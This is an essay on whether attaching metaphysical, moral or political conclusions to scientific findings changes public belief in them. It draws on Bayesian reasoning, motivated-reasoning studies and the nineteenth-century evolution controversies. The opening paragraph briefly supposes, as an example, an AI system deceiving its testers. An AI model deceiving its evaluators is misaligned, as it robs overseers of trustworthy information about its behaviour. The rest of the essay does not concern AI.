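# How attaching philosophical or political conclusions to technical findings affects public acceptance of the findings

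## What is attached to a finding, and why could it change belief in it?

Scientific results often reach the public together with a claim about what they mean. For example, a biologist might explain how species descend from one another and add that there is no God. A climate scientist might report a warming trend and call for a carbon tax, or a researcher who has watched an AI system deceive its testers might ask governments to halt its development. In each case, the added claim goes beyond the result. Psychologists, political scientists and historians have studied whether adding such a claim changes how many people believe the result, and in which direction. Scientists get conflicting advice, since they are told that they will lose the public's trust if they go beyond the facts, but also that they will lose its attention if they don't say why the facts matter.

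A *finding* is a technical or empirical result, stated without any claim about what it means for life, morals or policy. An *attached conclusion* is a metaphysical, moral or political claim that someone presents with a finding, although the finding alone does not establish it. A person needs a further assumption, the *bridge premise*, to get from the finding to the conclusion.

Suppose a doctor tells a patient that her afternoon coffee shortens her sleep by forty minutes a night, and that she should give it up. The first claim is the finding, and the second is the attached conclusion. The bridge premise, which the doctor probably never says aloud, is that forty minutes of sleep are worth more to her than the coffee. She may keep a sleep diary, discover that the doctor was right about the forty minutes, and still drink coffee because she likes it, without making a mistake. She could also doubt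 the finding and give up coffee anyway, to save money.

People can attach different kinds of conclusions to the same finding. For example, damage to certain parts of the brain can make a person impulsive. One commentator concludes that the mind is nothing more than the brain, which is a metaphysical conclusion, a claim about what exists. Another draws the moral conclusion that people with such damage deserve no blame for what they do. A law professor draws a policy conclusion, that courts should order brain scans before sentencing. A candidate for office draws a partisan one, that anyone who respects neuroscience should vote for her party. Each conclusion needs different support beyond the finding itself. The metaphysical conclusion needs an argument that no immaterial soul could work through a brain and be impaired when the brain is damaged. The policy needs scans that work, a budget, and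 a view of what punishment is for. The partisan appeal needs most of that, plus a judgement on the party's other positions.

It also matters who attaches the conclusion. The scientist who made the finding may do it in an interview. Supporters may do it without asking her: campaigners for sentencing reform will cite the brain research whatever she thinks of prisons. Opponents may do it to discredit the finding, by saying that if the neuroscientists are right, nobody is responsible for anything. The logical link, if there is one, is the same in each case, but what a listener can learn about the scientist depends on who draws it. An opponent's caricature gives no information about her motives, though a listener may mistake it for her own view.

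### What the studies measure

Researchers in this area measure at least five outcomes: belief in the finding, the speaker's credibility (how competent, honest and well-meaning she seems), trust in her field, support for a policy, and behaviour. Acceptance here means only the first of these, belief that the finding is true.

Belief in a finding, willingness to act on it, trust in the scientist and trust in the field can easily differ. A coffee drinker can believe a finding about coffee without acting on it. *A method for evaluating cognitively informed micro-targeted campaign strategies* surveys earlier research and reports that credibility increases people's intention to vote but not necessarily their actual voting. A listener can also decide that one chemist is a crank without thinking less of chemistry.

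People may judge a source more credible without being more persuaded by its claims. In *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model*, Young and de‐Wit (2025) showed 724 British participants a cartoon in which a man learns what neutral experts found about a tax policy, then sees a newspaper's headline about the same policy. He later sees the newspaper's headline about a crime policy, on which he has no other evidence. The better the experts' evidence supported the tax headline, the more expert and less biased participants judged the newspaper. For each step up a five-step scale of support, expertise ratings rose by about 3 points and bias ratings fell by about 5, both on 100-point scales. But the level of support for the tax headline had no statistically detectable effect on how much the crime headline changed belief. Young and de‐Wit made that comparison post hoc, and the data do not rule out the positive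 effect they had expected. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a drop in a scientist's credibility score means an equal drop in belief in her findings.

### Logical coupling

The simplest way for a conclusion to act on belief in a finding is through logic. Write F for the finding and C for the conclusion. A person's probability for C splits into the part that goes with F and the part that doesn't:

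P(C) = P(C given F) × P(F) + P(C given not F) × P(not F)

The second part can't be negative, so P(C) is at least P(C given F) × P(F). Dividing both sides by P(C given F) shows that P(F), the belief in the finding, can be at most P(C) / P(C given F).

A listener who gives C a probability of 0.1 and thinks that F certainly implies C can give F a probability of at most 0.1 while she holds both views. If she thinks P(C given F) is only 0.5, the maximum is 0.2. Her probability for F will usually have to be lower than the maximum, because C could be true without F. If she thinks C has a 5% chance of being true if F is false, the equation gives a P(F) of about 0.05 when P(C given F) is 1, and about 0.11 when it is 0.5.

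The inequality links three probabilities but does not determine which of them has to change. Someone who gives the finding (F) a probability of 0.6 and the conclusion (C) 0.1, and then hears that F implies C, can lower her belief in F, raise her belief in C, or reject the bridge. She can reject it and keep her original probabilities consistently if she puts P(C given F) at one in six or less. If she instead takes the bridge on trust, having previously thought that F and C were unrelated, Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, lowers F from 0.6 to 0.13 and raises C from 0.1 to 0.22. F falls so far because she has to rule out the combination "F true, C false", to which she had given a probability of 0.54. If she had started with C at 0.9, F would have fallen only from 0.60 to 0.57.

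Attaching a conclusion to a finding therefore reduces belief in the finding when the audience thinks the conclusion is unlikely and also believes that the finding entails it. An opponent who convinces people that a finding entails something they reject does as much harm by this mechanism as the scientist would by saying so herself. Scientists who want to protect the finding can argue that it doesn't entail the conclusion.

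None of this carries over directly to recommendations. "Ban wood stoves" is neither true nor false, so it has no probability for the ceiling to limit. Some philosophers hold that "we ought to ban wood stoves" can be true, in which case one can write the inequality down. But P(we ought to, given F) depends on the listener's values and on what the ban would cost, and she can set it near zero without contradicting any evidence about smoke.

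Suppose that, if a finding about stove smoke is true, a ban would prevent 100 units of damage at a cost of 30. The ban is then worth having for anyone who gives the finding a probability above 0.3. Someone who puts the cost at 120 will oppose the ban even if she is certain the finding is true, so her opposition doesn't show what she believes about the smoke. If people do come to doubt a problem because they dislike the proposed remedy, which psychologists call *solution aversion*, the probability ceiling doesn't justify their doubt, and something else must explain it.

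### Inference about the speaker

Most listeners never see the data behind a finding, so they rely on a scientist's word. The more likely she would have been to report the finding even if it were false, the weaker her word is as evidence.

A listener who gives a finding a probability of 0.5 would change that belief by different amounts depending on who reports it, even if the words are identical. A neutral scientist would report the finding with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false. Her report makes the finding nine times as likely to be true as false, so the listener's belief rises to 0.90. The listener thinks an advocate would report it with probability 0.95 if it were true and 0.4 if it were false, because it suits her cause, so her report raises belief only to 0.70. A reluctant speaker, such as an oil company's geologist reporting that the climate is warming, might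 report the finding with probability 0.6 if it were true and only 0.02 if it were false, which would raise belief to 0.97.

Young and de‐Wit turned this sort of reasoning into a formal model. Their source is biased with some probability, and a biased source says whatever favours its own side. An unbiased source tells the truth if it is expert and guesses if it isn't. With an expertise of 0.8 and no bias, the source reports a true finding 90% of the time and a false one 10% of the time, like the neutral scientist above. If there is a one-in-three chance of bias towards the finding, those rates become 93% and 40%, and belief falls to 0.70, much as for the advocate. If the bias is against the finding instead, the rates become 60% and 7%, and belief returns to 0.90. Raising it to 0.97, the extra credit for reluctance, requires a further assumption that reluctance holds back false reports more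 than true ones. That is plausible, since a scientist may check twice before publishing something that embarrasses her own side.

In a separate experiment, Young and de‐Wit gave 145 British participants six short dialogues about government policies in a fictional country. In each, one character passed on the opinion of either the head of a policy research institute or a construction worker. This source normally supported the government, normally supported the opposition, or favoured neither. Participants judged what the other character should now believe. Expert sources moved belief more than inexpert ones, and neutral sources moved it more than biased ones as a group. Among biased sources, those who spoke against their own side moved belief more than those who spoke for it. The model's predictions accounted for 95% of the variation in average belief across conditions.

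Construction workers who spoke against their own side sometimes moved belief slightly more than neutral construction workers did, but institute heads who did so moved it no more than neutral institute heads. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that experts persuade less when they argue for their own side than that they persuade more when they argue against it. The setting was artificial, since participants reasoned on behalf of a fictional character about a country where they had no party. The analysis left out 79 of the 224 people recruited, mostly because they had failed memory checks.

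An attached conclusion gives a listener evidence about what kind of scientist is speaking. Suppose a listener thinks that half of all scientists are like the neutral one above and half are like the advocate, and that neutral scientists add a political conclusion to their results one time in ten, while advocates do so six times in ten. A scientist who adds the conclusion is then probably an advocate (six chances in seven), and her report raises belief in the finding from 0.5 to 0.73. A scientist who leaves it out raises belief to 0.83. The difference is moderate, and both reports raise belief well above its starting point. By this mechanism, an attached conclusion usually makes a scientist's report weaker evidence for the finding, but doesn't normally make it evidence against the finding.

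A conclusion attached to a finding can lower belief in the finding if it makes people distrust the source enough. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* reports experiments in which people believed a claim more after hearing it from a reliable source and less after hearing it from an unreliable one. Sources were also rated as more reliable after making claims that people expected. A scientist who adds a conclusion that her audience finds absurd may therefore seem less reliable, which may in turn reduce belief in her finding.

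The same pattern appears in real politics, where feelings run stronger. In *Processing political misinformation*, participants read statements that Donald Trump had made while campaigning, with or without his name on them. His name lowered belief among Democrats and raised it among Republicans who supported him, while Republicans who didn't support him moved less. A Cambridge thesis, *A Bayesian Network Model of Political Belief Polarisation*, describes how such reactions could reinforce themselves even if everyone is rational. People attribute bias to those they disagree with, discount what those sources tell them next, move closer to their allies' views, and so find more to disagree with.

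### Motivated reasoning, and the dispute over it

Many psychologists think people sometimes reason towards the answer they want. In *identity-protective reasoning*, the motive is to stay in line with a group one belongs to. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* attributes that motive to people's ties to the groups they live among. It argues that very few ordinary people define themselves by an ideology, and that political outlook is just a decent indicator of who their friends are. A person's opinion about the climate can considerably affect her friendships but not the climate, so she has an incentive to agree with her friends. An attached conclusion could then make people less likely to believe a finding by associating it with the other side.

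Supporters of this account note that the members of the public who know the most science are also the most divided along cultural lines over climate change. If ignorance or carelessness were the problem, we would expect them to be the least divided.

It is hard to tell whether someone doubts a finding because they want it to be false or because they sincerely have reason to doubt it, since people in both positions respond to evidence in much the same way. Two kinds of experiment have dominated the field. In one, researchers describe the same study as having reached a welcome or an unwelcome result and see how people rate it. In the other, they attribute the same information to the participant's own party or to the rival one and compare the ratings. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argued that neither design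 isolates motivation, because each manipulation changes other things as well. Someone who already has good reason to think a claim is false, for example, should suspect the methods of a study that supports it.

*Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* (Little, 2021) shows formally that, in a natural model of beliefs shaped by both accuracy and wishes, every motivated person has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an unmotivated reasoner who ends up with identical beliefs after any piece of evidence. In log-odds form, Bayes' rule adds a term for the evidence to the log-odds of the prior. In the simplest case, wishful thinking adds a fixed bonus to that total, and the result is the same as if an unmotivated reasoner had started with a higher prior. For example, someone who starts at 0.5 and quadruples the odds because she likes the answer will behave like someone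 who started at 0.8.

Two groups can move in opposite directions on the same evidence even when both update their beliefs rationally, so such a split is not by itself evidence of irrationality. *Rational Irrationality* (Cook and Lewandowsky, 2016) showed this using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities. The split can occur if one group distrusts the source enough.

Support for the claim about knowledge and division has also weakened somewhat. *Reasoning about climate change* (2023) cites correlational work in which the link between cognitive sophistication and partisan bias disappeared once researchers controlled for what people already believed about the climate. Its own experiment put people under time pressure or gave them a memory task while they judged arguments about human-caused warming. Thinking more brought their judgements closer to their prior beliefs, but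 it did not magnify the effect of party after controlling for those beliefs. *Bayesian or biased?* compared people's final beliefs with an unbiased benchmark and found that more analytic thinkers were closer to it. These results don't rule out motivated reasoning, because identity may well have shaped people's prior beliefs years before the experiments.

Some designs are better at separating motivated reasoning from ordinary updating, which Thaler (2020) set out to do in *The Fake News Effect*. As Little and Nunnari (2025) describe the design in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, participants give their median estimate of some quantity and then receive a message, which may be true or false, that the right answer is above or below that estimate. Since participants consider both equally likely, the direction of the message carries no information about whether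 to trust it. Participants nonetheless tended to trust messages that would move their beliefs in the direction they wanted, which prior belief can't explain. The design is unrealistic, though, since hardly any news takes this form.

Little and Nunnari's own method uses natural information and varies the order. A Bayesian who learns two facts reaches the same belief whichever comes first, but a motivated reasoner might not, because a fact that triggers a motive can only distort the reading of what comes after it. Little and Nunnari recruited 1,500 Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans and showed them six real ballot propositions, each of which had supporters and opponents in both parties. Participants saw which party's politicians backed the measure and a reason for or against it, in random order. An endorsement from their own party moved voting intention more than twice as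 much as a favourable reason did. They also rated reasons that fitted their prior view about 10 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale. Older studies would have counted both results as signs of bias. But the endorsement had no larger effect when it came first, so the test found no evidence of motivated processing.

In their second experiment, Little and Nunnari left out the parties and randomly assigned each participant to write for or against a proposition. Some participants learned their side before reading the background information, and others only afterwards. Among those who learned it afterwards, people assigned to argue in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the measure than people assigned to argue against. The gap was nearly 12% among those who knew from the outset, because knowing which side they had to defend changed how they took in the same facts.

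This is probably the best evidence available on when motives distort reasoning, but it is weaker on identity, because people risk little by dissenting on propositions that have supporters in both parties. A test on a topic that already divides the parties might come out differently, and Little himself concedes that no design is likely to detect a motive that affects only people's prior beliefs.

Two further studies examined whether events can overcome such motives. In *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?*, Onishi (2026) used a nationally representative survey that was in the field when a video was unexpectedly released in Britain's Partygate scandal, over parties in government offices during the pandemic. Even supporters of the governing party rated the government's performance lower afterwards. Onishi attributes this to the clear evidence, the severity of the misconduct, and the ease of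 placing blame. Robin Bayes examined whether living through extreme weather makes partisans, especially on the right, reason more accurately about the climate, and found little support for the idea. Unlike the video, a heatwave does not directly show who caused it, and most scientific findings are closer to the heatwave in this respect.

Thaler's design and the arguing experiment both show that motivated reasoning exists. It is unknown how much of the public's resistance to findings it explains, because the experiments usually cited for it can't separate it from prior belief and distrust of the source. If listeners doubt a finding because they believe a bad bridge premise or distrust the speaker, a scientist can correct the premise or find a speaker they trust, but better arguments may do very little if listeners doubt it to keep their friends.

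The arguing experiment also suggests that the timing of a conclusion may matter, although nobody in it was judging a scientific finding. Attaching a conclusion encourages people to take sides. If it comes before the evidence, those who reject it may read the evidence looking for holes, as debaters do, whereas if it comes at the end, they will already have read the evidence.

### When the conclusion is welcome

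Every mechanism described so far can also increase belief in a finding. People may be more willing to accept a finding if it is attached to a conclusion they already hold or would like to hold.

Solving the same equation for the finding gives P(F) = (P(C) − P(C given not F)) / (P(C given F) − P(C given not F)). If the conclusion is certain given F and has a probability of 0.2 without it, a person who gives C a probability of 0.9 is committed to giving F about 0.88, while a person who gives C 0.3 is committed to about 0.13. They may have seen the same data, or none. The first person's estimate is reasonable if she has independent evidence for C, because that is also evidence for F. If she believes C because it comforts her, the comfort has influenced her view of the science.

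Shared values also change what people infer about the speaker. People mostly agree with their allies, so they have less reason to suspect an ally of bias. If a scientist attaches a progressive conclusion to her result, conservatives may therefore see her as the advocate in the earlier example and end at 0.70, while progressives may see her as a neutral expert and end at 0.90. Young and de‐Wit suggest that such perceptions might explain some of what researchers have attributed to party loyalty, but this remains a proposal because their experiments did not include real parties.

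People may also accept a finding because of what it offers them. A result about the age of the universe or the origin of altruism is dry by itself, but people have a reason to read about it, remember it and repeat it when it is attached to a story about humanity's place in nature or a cause they already work for. Some of this affects only attention rather than belief, but people can't accept a finding they never hear of. And in Thaler's experiment, the participants who trusted the messages they liked had no better reason to trust them than liking them.

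An attached conclusion can lower belief in a finding among one part of an audience and raise it among another, so the average effect can mislead. Suppose the conclusion lowers belief by ten points among a third of the public, raises it by ten points among another third, and leaves the rest unchanged. A survey experiment that reports only the mean will show no effect, even though the public has become more divided.

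## What happened when nineteenth-century scientists offered evolution as a worldview?

Evolution had a divided audience, and the scientists who defended it disagreed about how to present it. The finding was that living species, including our own, descend from earlier ones. Charles Darwin, who also proposed natural selection as the main cause, kept religious argument out of his public defence of the theory. The Irish physicist John Tyndall used evolution to argue that science should take over questions claimed by theology. In Germany, the zoologist Ernst Haeckel built a philosophy around evolution that he hoped would replace Christianity. All three defended much the same science, so their experiences allow a rough comparison of strategies.

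### Darwin keeps to the science

*On the Origin of Species* (1859) contains almost nothing about humans. Near the end, Darwin promised that "light will be thrown on the origin of man and his history", but he did not return to the subject until he published *The Descent of Man* twelve years later.

Darwin was happy, however, to circulate someone else's religious conclusion. Asa Gray, a Harvard botanist and devout Christian, had written articles arguing that natural selection was compatible with belief in a designed world. Gray suggested that God might have guided variation along useful lines, which Darwin did not accept. Darwin nevertheless agreed, in a letter to Gray of 11 December 1860, to pay half the cost of reprinting the articles as a pamphlet, *Natural selection not inconsistent with natural theology*. (Natural theology is the attempt to learn about God from nature.) The two men paid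 for 250 copies. Darwin told Gray in a letter of 26–7 February 1861 that he had sent 100 of them to men of science and others to reviewers and libraries. He expected the pamphlet to help the case for natural selection. His son Francis wrote in *The Life and Letters* that Darwin believed it had reduced opposition and made converts.

Darwin therefore did not rely on silence alone. In his pamphlet, Gray disputed the premise used to infer atheism from evolution and added a conclusion of his own that Christian readers would welcome. Darwin agreed with at least the first part. In an 1879 private letter, he told John Fordyce that it was absurd to doubt that a man could be both an ardent theist and an evolutionist, and gave Gray as an example, according to the Darwin Correspondence Project's summary.

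A year later the secularist writer Edward Aveling asked Darwin for permission to dedicate a popular book about Darwin's work to him. Darwin declined in a letter of 13 October 1880, because a dedication would suggest that he approved of the publication. He added that direct arguments against Christianity and theism seemed to have "hardly any effect on the public", and that the gradual advance of science did more for freedom of thought. He wrote that he had always avoided writing on religion for that reason.

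In this letter, Darwin was giving his opinion on whether attacks on religion change people's minds about religion. He did not claim that such attacks make people doubt evolution. He also admitted that he might have been "unduly biassed" by the pain an attack would cause some members of his family, so he held back partly for their sake.

Darwin's restraint did not stop other people from attaching conclusions to his work. Historian Bernard Lightman's *On Tyndall's Belfast Address, 1874* describes how critics linked *The Descent of Man* to the poet Algernon Swinburne, whom they considered politically radical and sexually depraved. Darwin altered the book to avoid any hint of indecency. The socialist Henry Hyndman dismissed Darwin and his ally Thomas Henry Huxley as friends of capitalism because they emphasized competition so heavily.

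### Tyndall in Belfast

On 19 August 1874, Tyndall gave the presidential address to the British Association for the Advancement of Science before about 2,000 people in Belfast. He described the history of science as a long struggle by atomists against belief in gods and against churchmen, and finished with Darwin and the conservation of energy. He then said that matter contained "the promise and potency of all terrestrial life", and that scientists would take "the entire domain of cosmological theory" from theology but leave poetry and emotion to religion.

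Common descent doesn't by itself establish Tyndall's conclusion. A person could accept that humans and apes share ancestors and still think that God made the first living thing. Darwin had been cautious about how life began, but Tyndall wasn't. To reach Tyndall's conclusion, the person would also have to assume that natural causes explain the origin of life and the mind, and that religion gives no knowledge of anything beyond those causes.

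Diarmid Finnegan, a geographer who has studied the episode, describes the reaction in The Irish Times' *How Irish scientist John Tyndall supercharged the modern debate on consciousness* (2024). Preachers across Belfast attacked Tyndall the following Sunday. At the end of October, Ireland's Catholic bishops published a condemnation half as long as the address, and around the same time leading Presbyterians organised a series of lectures against his philosophy. Tyndall protested that he was neither an atheist nor a crude materialist. He had said in the address that materialism was a fruitful method but could not be a complete philosophy of life. His critics quoted "promise and potency", and most ignored this qualification.

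Lightman compares how British periodicals treated Tyndall before and after his Belfast address. Before it, reviewers had mostly written well of him, with some reservations, and had not called him a materialist. Afterwards they portrayed him as dishonest, foreign in his ideas and morally suspect. Some objected to his choice of occasion as much as to what he said. A writer in *Blackwood's Edinburgh Magazine* complained that he had used a "place of privilege" to air private religious opinions that had nothing to do with the Association's business. Others extended the charge to his colleagues, arguing that he represented modern science in general.

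So Tyndall's own credibility fell, at least among people who wrote for periodicals, and critics tried to discredit his whole circle too. It is harder to show that anyone stopped believing a finding because of the address, but there are two hints. Three days after Belfast, *Professor Tyndall's Address* in The Spectator called the speech "splendid" and its conclusion "dreary". It also described the conservation of energy as a "dogma" that Tyndall accepted much as a Catholic accepts infallibility. Conservation of energy was one of the best-supported results in physics, and the article seems to have treated it with suspicion because of the conclusions Tyndall had drawn from it. After 1877, a critic in the *Quarterly Review* cited a German pathologist to argue that Tyndall had presented human evolution as established when it was mere speculation.

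Lightman, however, reports that Tyndall, Huxley and their allies dominated the politics of British science in the 1870s and 1880s, so they still had plenty of authority even if the address reduced it.

### The quarrel at Munich

The German pathologist was Rudolf Virchow, and the critic was using Virchow's dispute with his former student Haeckel. Haeckel's philosophy, which he called *monism*, was that everything, from falling stones to human consciousness, obeys a single law of cause and effect and can ultimately be reduced to the mechanics of atoms. In his account of the dispute, published in English as *Freedom in Science and Teaching* (1879) with a preface by Huxley, Haeckel distinguished monism from the theory of descent, and the theory of descent from Darwin's natural selection. He complained that his opponents kept confusing the three.

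Haeckel described descent as an indispensable part of monism. If monism implies descent, monism can't be more probable than descent, but a Catholic who gives monism a 1% chance can still give descent 90%. Haeckel's claim therefore gave people who rejected monism no reason to reject descent. But he also told his readers that they had to choose between natural evolution and supernatural creation, with no third possibility. Anyone who believed him about this, and was nearly sure that God had created the species, had to reject descent. Gray's pamphlet had offered the third possibility that Haeckel ruled out, that God creates species by means of descent.

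On 18 September 1877, at the fiftieth meeting of German naturalists and physicians in Munich, Haeckel proposed replacing Church dogma with a natural religion founded on reason, which would derive the human sense of duty from the social instincts of animals. He also wanted evolution taught in schools. Sommerey (2014), in *‘Illegal Science’*, presents him as demanding its immediate inclusion, at the expense of religion. In the milder passage that Haeckel later reprinted from his speech, he called an extensive reform of teaching inevitable but left practising teachers to decide how much of the theory to introduce at once and in what order.

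Virchow, the founder of cellular pathology and a leading liberal politician, answered four days later in a speech he published in English as *The freedom of science in the modern state* (1878). Neither man heard the other, since Haeckel left Munich on the 19th and Virchow arrived on the 20th. Virchow made several separate arguments, which we can follow through the passages Haeckel quoted and the summary in Huxley's preface.

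Virchow first argued that German scientists were free to investigate and publish what they liked, but that to keep this freedom they had to separate what they had established from what they merely suspected. Schools should teach only what was certain, and he said nobody could yet teach human descent from apes, or from any other animal, as an achievement of science. He also accepted that if the theory was as certain as Haeckel thought, schools had to teach it.

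Virchow also objected to the worldview. He warned that any attempt to replace the Church's teaching with a religion of descent would fail and would greatly endanger "the position of science in general". His warning is an early and very explicit version of the claim that attaching philosophical or political conclusions to scientific findings damages the science.

Finally, Virchow asked his audience to imagine the theory of descent in the head of a socialist. He hoped it would not bring on Germany the horrors that similar theories had brought on a neighbouring country. His listeners would have understood him to mean the Paris Commune, the revolutionary government of 1871. It was Virchow, not Haeckel, who linked evolution to socialism, and he did so as a warning.

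Haeckel replied in 1878 that Virchow's demand for certainty would leave nothing to teach. Physicists taught a theory of light that assumed an ether nobody had detected, and chemists drew arrangements of atoms nobody had seen. Virchow himself had taught a theory of connective tissue that turned out to be false, but Haeckel thought it had still been useful. He thought no single experiment could prove descent, because the case for it rested on the whole body of biological evidence.

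This was a good reply to the rule as Haeckel stated it, but it doesn't settle what schools should teach thirteen-year-olds. Huxley thought the evidence for evolution was sufficient, and noted that the human fossils then known were too recent to count against it. But he agreed with Virchow that schools should not make evolution a prominent subject, because pupils should first learn about nature as it is before taking up hard questions about origins. He also asked why Virchow did not similarly object to schools teaching Bible stories as fact.

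Haeckel's answers on socialism don't fit together well. He argued that evolution shows equality to be impossible, and that if natural selection resembles any political tendency, it is an aristocratic one, since only a chosen minority survives. He then warned that applying scientific theories directly to politics is dangerous, and admitted that he had exceeded his competence when he had done so. The warning alone would have been enough, and by replacing the socialist conclusion with an aristocratic one, he gave democrats a reason to dislike the theory and accepted Virchow's assumption that it had political implications. Huxley did better by asking Virchow to explain what connected evolution with revolution. He also said that some of Haeckel's favourite speculations, such as the "plastidule-soul" supposed to belong to the smallest units of living matter, were not a necessary part of evolution.

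Darwin privately sided with Haeckel. In a letter of about April 1879, he agreed with all of Haeckel's reply to Virchow and called Virchow's conduct shameful. He evidently did not think everyone had to be as reticent as he was.

### From Lippstadt to the Prussian curriculum

By the time of the Munich speeches, German newspapers had been arguing for months about Hermann Müller, a respected botanist who taught biology in the Prussian town of Lippstadt. He used Haeckel's works in his lessons, along with parts of a book by Carus Sterne that conservatives considered atheistic. In 1877, according to Sommerey, newspapers accused him of turning pupils against Christianity, and one Protestant minister warned parents to guard their children. A finding of open contempt for Christianity would probably have ended his career. Müller changed his lessons, sued the newspapers for libel and won. Other teachers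 could still see that teaching evolution might endanger their careers.

The politics got much worse after two men tried to kill the German emperor in May and June 1878, and the public blamed the socialists. In the preface to his reply, dated 24 June, Haeckel complained that the conservative *Kreuz-Zeitung* had traced the attacks directly to the theory of descent. In a parliamentary speech that Sommerey dates to the same year, the conservative Wilhelm von Hammerstein said that if schools taught "Haeckel's Darwinism" and filled pupils with materialism, the authorities would be responsible for a generation of atheists, nihilists and communists.

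In 1882, the Prussian education ministry removed all biology from the final years of secondary school. Biology lessons returned to those years in 1908, judging by the title of an article Sommerey cites, but biology that included evolution became compulsory only in 1925.

Sommerey, who draws on Robert Richards's biography of Haeckel among other works, holds Haeckel's evolutionism largely responsible for this. Some evidence supports her view. Müller's pupils learned about the theory of descent through Haeckel and Sterne, so they encountered the finding and the worldview together. Hammerstein also objected to materialism and its consequences, without arguing that the theory was false.

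However, as Sommerey acknowledges, the ministry did not name evolution in its guidelines. It wrote only that certain theoretical hypotheses belonged in professional studies. That is close to Virchow's argument about evidence, which he could have made even if Haeckel had never mentioned religion. Officials may have believed this argument, or they may have used it as a respectable excuse for a decision they had made out of fear of atheism and socialism. Common descent also contradicts a literal reading of Genesis even without monism, so some of Müller's accusers would probably have attacked him whatever books he used.

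Virchow may have helped to bring about the harm he predicted. He had warned that a religion of descent would endanger science, and within five years biology had lost its place in the upper school classes. Haeckel noted with alarm in 1878 that members of the Prussian parliament treated Virchow as a leading authority on education while they were preparing a new education law. If his influence did contribute, some of the damage came from a fellow scientist publicly linking the theory to socialism, a link Haeckel rejected.

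### Haeckel's readers

On a rival reading of the same history, the worldview made the science popular. Haeckel's popular books became a main source of evolutionary ideas for the German public, and Sommerey reports that during his lifetime he sold more books worldwide than Darwin. *The Riddle of the Universe* (1899), his most popular statement of monism, sold hundreds of thousands of copies in German alone. The curriculum decision may have helped him, because pupils who could not learn about evolution in class could read about it in Haeckel. One former pupil remembered that everyone carried an unofficial volume of Haeckel to school with the official New Testament.

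By comparison, Darwin and Gray printed 250 pamphlets and sent many of them to people who already followed the debate. Darwin was trying to reduce opposition among scientists and reviewers, whereas Haeckel wrote for people who wanted to know what evolution meant for their lives. Many of Haeckel's readers would probably never have picked up a book of comparative anatomy that had no philosophy in it.

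But the sales figures don't show that the philosophy made anyone believe in descent. Some buyers will have been freethinkers who already accepted evolution, and others bought the books to refute them. Haeckel was also a gifted illustrator and a vigorous writer, and his books might have sold well without the attacks on the Church. The comparison with Darwin also favours him a little, because he outlived Darwin by 37 years and kept publishing. *The Riddle of the Universe* came out forty years after the *Origin*, too late to have helped win over the first generation of scientists.

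No one knows how many readers stopped reading Haeckel in disgust and thought less of evolution because of him. He may have both helped and hurt acceptance of the theory, winning over secular workers and students while hardening pastors and conservative officials against it.

### Why these cases can't settle the question

We can't isolate the effect of Haeckel's worldview on belief in evolution, because we can't observe a Prussia in which he published the zoology and kept quiet about the Church. The only available comparison is with Darwin's Britain, which had different churches, schools and politics, and where people were not trying to explain attempts on an emperor's life, as Prussians were in 1878. The men's circumstances also differed. Darwin was a wealthy private gentleman writing books, Tyndall was speaking as president of a national society in a city with strong Protestant and Catholic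 churches, and Haeckel was a professor at Jena, outside Prussia, under a sympathetic grand duke. Any of these differences could explain why the reception differed.

The direction of cause is also uncertain. Scientists may have attacked the Church because they expected hostility, in which case some of the hostility that followed their attacks already existed. Lightman's comparison of the press before and after Tyndall's Belfast address comes closest to addressing this problem, because it follows one man through one event. But it covers reviewers' opinions of Tyndall, and nobody surveyed their readers about human evolution.

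Acceptance also changed differently among scientists, schools and the public. Haeckel quoted the zoologist Oscar Schmidt's guess that perhaps 99% of working zoologists accepted descent. Schmidt was an ally and hadn't run a survey, but even if his guess was far too high, most specialists had already accepted the theory when the ministry removed biology from the upper classes. Haeckel's readership grew while biology was missing from those classes. A historian's judgment of whether the worldview did harm therefore depends on which group they study. The evidence about the ordinary public consists of sermons, letters to newspapers and sales figures, which come mostly from people with strong feelings either way. Direct evidence on whether the same account of evolution persuades fewer people when it is presented with atheism came only from later experiments that varied nothing else.

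## Does linking evolution to atheism lower its acceptance today?

Many American biology students think that evolution rules out God, even after studying it in a course. *Accepting Evolution Means You Can't Believe in God* (Barnes, Dunlop, Sinatra and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 1,081 students near the end of introductory biology courses that included evolution, at a large public university in the southwestern United States. The students were asked to list the religious ideas a person would have to reject to accept evolution. About 48% wrote that the person would have to reject God or religion in general, and 41% mentioned literal readings of scripture, such as the stories of Adam and Eve or Noah's Ark.

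Common descent contradicts a literal reading of Genesis, but it conflicts with belief in God only if someone adds another assumption. They might assume that God would never have used such a slow and wasteful method, or that nobody should believe in a God whom biologists don't need to explain life.

The students also rated their own acceptance of evolution from 0 to 100. Barnes, Dunlop and colleagues used a statistical model to predict the scores of a biology major with top grades. If she was among the least religious students, her predicted score was 100 whether or not she had written that evolution excludes God. If she was highly religious, it was 75 if she had not written this and 41 if she had. Logical coupling would produce this pattern, because the least religious students have no reason to resist the conclusion.

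However, a student who is sure both that God exists and that evolution rules out God should, by strict logic, score close to zero rather than 41. Some of these students probably accept parts of evolution, such as small changes within a species. Others may not firmly believe that evolution rules out God, or may have written down something they had heard.

The wording of the question may also have inflated the 48%, because it suggested that accepting evolution requires giving up some religious idea. Barnes, Dunlop and colleagues acknowledge that some students may have written "God" when they meant God's separate creation of each species. They therefore ran a second survey, of 1,898 students in eight states, which offered nine descriptions of how God and evolution might be related. Students picked the description closest to their own view, and then the one they thought best represented the scientific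 view. For the scientific view, 56.5% picked the description in which all life evolved and no God ever played any role, while 30.5% picked the one in which all life evolved and it is uncertain whether God was involved. Among non-religious students, 72% chose the atheistic description, compared with 35% of highly religious students.

Highly religious students who chose the atheistic description accepted evolution less than those who chose the uncertain one. They also felt less comfortable learning about evolution and perceived more conflict between it and their own beliefs. The differences in acceptance were modest, with standardised coefficients of 0.14 to 0.18.

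The atheistic description in this second survey is a weaker claim than the paper's title. A person can believe in God and still think that God did not intervene in evolution, or that scientists wrongly exclude God from it.

Neither survey can show that seeing evolution as atheistic caused the lower acceptance, as Barnes, Dunlop and colleagues acknowledge. A student who rejects evolution because she reads Genesis literally may call it atheistic because her pastor does. The surveys also don't show where students got the idea. If it came from churches that oppose evolution, scientists could not have prevented it by keeping quiet about God.

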